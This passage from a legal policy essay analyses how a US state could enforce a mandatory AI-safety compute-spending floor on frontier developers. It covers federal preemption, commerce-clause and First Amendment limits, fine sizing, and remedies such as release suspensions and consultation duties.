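Bullock expects that, under the June draft, courts would have looked at what a state law does, whatever its wording. He cites National Meat Association v. Harris, a Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk. The court struck down the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from issuing. A floor that sets how a developer must divide its chips works as a command about development in much the same way.

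The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It appears to bar states from requiring the public reports and independent verification in Becker's bill, but its list of forbidden duties doesn't include the bill's spending percentage. California could argue that Congress would have listed spending if it had meant to stop states from regulating it. A developer could reply that the bill is a single scheme, and that a state can't keep the spending minimum once Congress has removed the only means of enforcing it. If California won, it would have a minimum but no regular audit, and the state's attorney general might have to get the compute records through an ordinary investigation.

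The act doesn't mention consultation either. A state could probably still make a developer meet with hospitals before releasing a model, but a duty to show them test results looks a lot like risk transparency. The act would also leave states free to set conditions on their own purchases, so California could require developers that want state contracts to meet a spending floor. The floor could apply only to work connected with those contracts, because courts have stopped states from using their purchases to regulate a company's other business.

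Anthropic's draft names the same three subjects, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays a Politico report. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*), so the dispute is over whether the draft is strong. Bullock called it pretty reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

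The risk of preemption has fallen since the election. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's November outline would let stronger state laws stand, although she hasn't released the full text. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. The July bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to start again. Even under Trahan's version, a developer could argue that a spending floor isn't "more protective" if it pulls engineers away from urgent repairs to meet a quota. The outline apparently doesn't say who would decide this.

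### How far a state's law can reach

The Constitution limits what a state may do to interstate trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. In National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork came from other states, so the law mostly changed how farmers elsewhere kept their pigs. All nine justices agreed that this effect alone did not make the law invalid. They divided over whether it burdened interstate trade too heavily, and the challenge failed 5–4. At least six justices still thought courts could strike down a law whose burden on that trade clearly exceeded its local benefits.

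California's best argument is that a spending floor is easier to defend than the pork law. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the state would mainly regulate decisions that companies make there. Protecting Californians from cyberattacks is also a more obvious local benefit than better treatment of pigs in Iowa.

A developer's best argument is that the pork law applied only to meat sold in California, while a floor on total compute would count chips in Texas that serve customers in Ohio. This argument is stronger the further the company is from California. California could answer it by applying the floor only to its own share of a developer's business, as states often do when they tax companies. That would make the floor easier to defend in court, but it would also require less of developers. If a tenth of the invented developer's sales were in California, its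 floor would fall from $7.5 billion to $750 million, less than the $1.2 billion it already spends.

Several states could also set spending floors. If California required 25% and New York 30%, a developer could satisfy both by spending 30%, as long as the two states counted the same work. If no project qualified in both, it would need to spend 55%. A court might decline to strike down the first state's law over a conflict that hadn't happened yet, but the risk of such a conflict strengthens the case for a national rule.

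### Compelled reports and compelled answers

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Since a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. California would argue that the share of compute used for safety is that kind of information, like the share of premiums that an insurer reports spending on care.

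The developer would answer that nobody can calculate the figure without taking sides, because a company that must report its preference training as capabilities research has to adopt the state's opinion on a question that divides experts. It can cite X Corp. v. Bonta, in which a federal appeals court in 2024 blocked California from making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar material. That argument seems weaker for compute than for hate speech, because an accounting category isn't a political opinion, and a state could let companies add a note disputing the category. Requiring a report of raw chip-hours by project would be legally safer still, though less useful to the public.

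A duty to respond to outside advice is harder to defend, because the developer would have to explain publicly why it thinks a water company's fears are exaggerated. Sending the explanation privately to a regulator might not solve the problem, because the same appeals court, also in 2024, blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful material. A duty to hold a meeting is easier to defend. Federal law has required American employers to bargain in good faith with unions since 1935, which already compels a good deal of speech.

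Under the proposal to count only published research, a developer could argue that the state was forcing it to publish billions of dollars' worth of papers. The state could reply that the company chooses the subject and the conclusions. Neither side seems to have a close precedent.

### Whether "safety" is too vague

A law violates due process if people can't tell what it requires, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. A statute that required developers to "spend 25% of compute on safety", with no further detail, would be open to challenge because even experts disagree about what counts as safety work.

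Courts allow more imprecision in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because companies can hire lawyers and ask the regulator what a rule means. Judges are likely to want more precision when the penalty is larger. A short list of qualifying work, combined with advance rulings on doubtful projects, would probably be clear enough. If the regulator approved a project in advance, the developer could count it toward the requirement even if the regulator later changed its mind. The state would lose some money to projects it regretted approving, but that is better than having a court strike down the whole law.

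### How large a fine would have to be

The invented developer would fall $6.3 billion short of a floor of 25% of compute. By ignoring the floor, it keeps that compute for other work. A fine removes the gain only if

fine × chance of being caught ≥ amount saved

If a developer saves $6.3 billion by skipping the required safety spending and has an even chance of being caught, the fine must reach $12.6 billion, almost a third of its revenue, to cancel out the expected gain. Actual penalties are far below both figures. The saving could be worth less than $6.3 billion, because safety work has some commercial value, or more, if the extra research it funds puts the company ahead of a rival.

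| Penalty | Maximum for the invented developer | Share of the $6.3 billion saved |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.02% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 6% |
| EU rate for general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.2 billion | 19% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for a year | $3.65 billion | 58% |
| Fine needed at an even chance of being caught | $12.6 billion | 200% |

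These laws don't contain a spending floor, so the table shows only how their penalties would compare if a legislature borrowed them to enforce one. Under the EU cap, the developer would gain more from underspending than it would pay in fines, even if it were certain to be caught. Reaching the required total under SB 53 would take 12,600 separate violations. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty could grow faster if a court treated each false entry in a compute report as a separate violation. Thirty-five such violations lasting a year would reach the total, though a developer would surely argue that they were all one violation.

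A legislature could avoid the problem by setting the fine as a multiple of the shortfall. If a company has an even chance of being caught, the multiple has to be two. The constitution forbids excessive fines, and a $12.6 billion fine would certainly be challenged on that ground. But a penalty tied to what the company gained is easier to defend than a large round number.

A fine that size is also dangerous when the measurement is poor. If the audit is off by 6% of total compute, an honest developer could appear to be $1.8 billion short and face a fine of $3.6 billion. The law should reserve the multiplied fine for companies that knowingly misreport, and require those that misclassify work in good faith to do the missing work.

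### Remedies other than a fine

Making the developer do the missing work also reduces the fine needed to deter it, because a company that is caught no longer keeps what it saved. At an even chance of being caught, the fine needed on top of that work falls from $12.6 billion to $6.3 billion. With the fine capped at 3% of revenue, the rule would deter the developer if the chance of being caught were at least 84%, which is demanding but no longer impossible.

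A developer that made up the shortfall later would still have had the use of the chips for a year, when a year's lead might be worth a lot. It could also rush through weak projects to meet the requirement. The law could instead make it pay the shortfall into an independent fund, where it would have no say over the research. California has another reason to prefer this arrangement. Its constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house for a new tax, and an ordinary levy would probably count as one, but penalties for breaking the law are exempt.

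Fines and repayments fall on shareholders, but personal certification puts some of the risk on the people who sign the reports. Since 2002 the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their accounts, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar rule for compute reports would make executives ask awkward questions before signing. But prosecutors have to prove that the executive knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule, was acquitted in 2005 although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Certification should work well against invented totals but badly against compute generously labelled as safety work, because an executive can honestly believe the label.

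A bar on releasing new models may cost a developer less than it seems. If a new model would bring in $200 million a month, a bar would have to last 31 months to cost $6.3 billion, though the loss would grow faster once customers started leaving for better models. The developer could also keep using the model internally, where the incidents of 2026 began. California's November report goes further, according to Wiblin. It puts the burden of proof on the company, and a court could make proof of compliance a condition of any further model development. That could cost a developer more than any of the fines in the table, and it wouldn't depend on anyone calculating the gain correctly.

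Federal officials would have no comparable power over a missed spending target. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary suspend development, release or internal use of a model only if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding. Anthropic's draft would also require a judge's approval. A company that spent 19% on safety instead of 25% would be breaking a rule without presenting an imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress would have to create a separate power to enforce spending targets.

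A state should probably make a developer do the missing work after an honest error, pay into a fund after a second failure, and stop developing more capable models if it refuses to open its records. The last penalty should depend on refusal because a regulator can prove a refusal without deciding what counts as safety.

### Enforcing consultation

A court can order a developer that failed to consult to do so properly, as the French courts did with La Poste. Such an order imposes little burden and is easy to justify, but it leaves the developer's decision in force. If criminals have already been using a model for six months, a hospital consulted about it can only suggest improvements to the next one. If the developer has published the model's weights, a court can't recall every copy.

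The alternative is to suspend the decision until the developer has consulted. The Dakota Access oil pipeline shows why this choice matters. After a tribe sued, a federal judge found in 2020 that the US Army Corps of Engineers should have studied the pipeline's environmental effects more fully. The judge cancelled the pipeline's permission to cross under a reservoir and ordered the company to empty the pipeline. An appeals court upheld the cancellation in 2021 but overturned the order to stop the oil, which kept flowing while the Corps worked on the study.

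A short suspension of a release can deter a developer from skipping consultation, because the omission is easy to detect. The people who should have been consulted know that nobody asked them, whereas outsiders cannot see how a developer uses its chips. If consultation would delay a release by 44 days and the developer is nearly certain to be caught skipping it, a suspension of a little over 44 days removes the advantage of doing so. If the chance of being caught were 50%, the suspension would have to last 88 days.

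Opponents would worry that any group could sue to delay a release over a minor fault, such as an invitation that came a day late. The law could suspend a release automatically only if the developer held no consultation or withheld test results it was required to share. For smaller faults, a court could order the developer to repeat the step while the model stayed available. The law must also let the people entitled to consultation go to court themselves. SB 53 allows only the attorney general to sue, and an official with other priorities may not pursue a missed meeting.

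### Relocation and foreign rivals

Industry groups often warn that strict rules will drive companies out of California. The Chamber of Progress said in 2025 that even SB 53 might signal to start-ups that they should build elsewhere (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). Wiblin replies that frontier companies couldn't move all their researchers out of the state within months, and that California can regulate companies that do business there wherever they are based.

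That argument is persuasive for 2027 but less so for 2030. A company can open its next office in Austin and let the San Francisco one shrink. It would also have to give up its California customers to escape the floor completely, but that might be worth doing. If a tenth of the invented developer's revenue came from California, it would give up $4 billion of sales to avoid moving $6.3 billion of compute. A 25% floor may be more than one state's market can support. A lower floor, or one that several large states adopted together, would be much harder to escape.

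Developers can't avoid a federal floor by moving to another state, so the argument against one is about competition with China. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named this as the argument he hears against safety rules. In Gan's model, moving one percentage point of compute from capabilities research to safety delays the final models by about three days. Raising the safety share from 4% to 25% by taking compute only from capabilities research would delay them by at least two months, and probably more, because each further point adds a longer delay. The United States could absorb that delay if its lead is a year, but if its lead is six weeks, a developer that no American regulator can inspect could move ahead.

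One reasonable reply is that some of the money would go on security, and a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model's weights, which Wiblin thinks China may already be doing. Another is that the United States could also seek similar duties abroad, though it would have trouble checking compliance. Liccardo plans a bill that would let American laboratories work with Chinese ones on shared safety measures and verification methods, which would be a necessary start. Neither reply helps much if a Chinese developer is about to overtake the Americans and won't slow down.

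### Smaller firms and the regulator's capacity

At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and may lead some services to withdraw from a state (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was talking about AI rules in general. A spending floor can exempt small companies entirely by using a threshold like that of the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

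An abrupt threshold creates its own problem, as it did in China's research tax break. If a 25% floor began at $3 billion of compute a year, a company that crossed the line would owe $750 million of safety work, so it might keep its compute spending just below $3 billion. Charging the rate only on compute above $3 billion would fix this. A company with a $4 billion bill would then owe $250 million. The invented developer would owe $6.75 billion instead of $7.5 billion, a small loss that seems worth accepting.

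The shortage of competent regulators is harder to fix by changing the wording of a law. Bullock argues that Illinois has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity to run a complicated audit scheme for out-of-state technology companies. California has more expertise nearby, but Wiblin, who supports its plan, concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. Developers could pay for the regulator through a fee. Charging the hypothetical developer 0.1% of its compute bill would raise $30 million a year, three times the budget of the federal AI centre. The regulator would still have to recruit people who understand frontier models on government salaries, and more funding alone may not achieve that quickly.

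Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028 by default. An urgency measure would apply as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. The faster routes are clearly better for shutdown powers. A spending floor might benefit from the default schedule if the state used 2027 to try out the audits.
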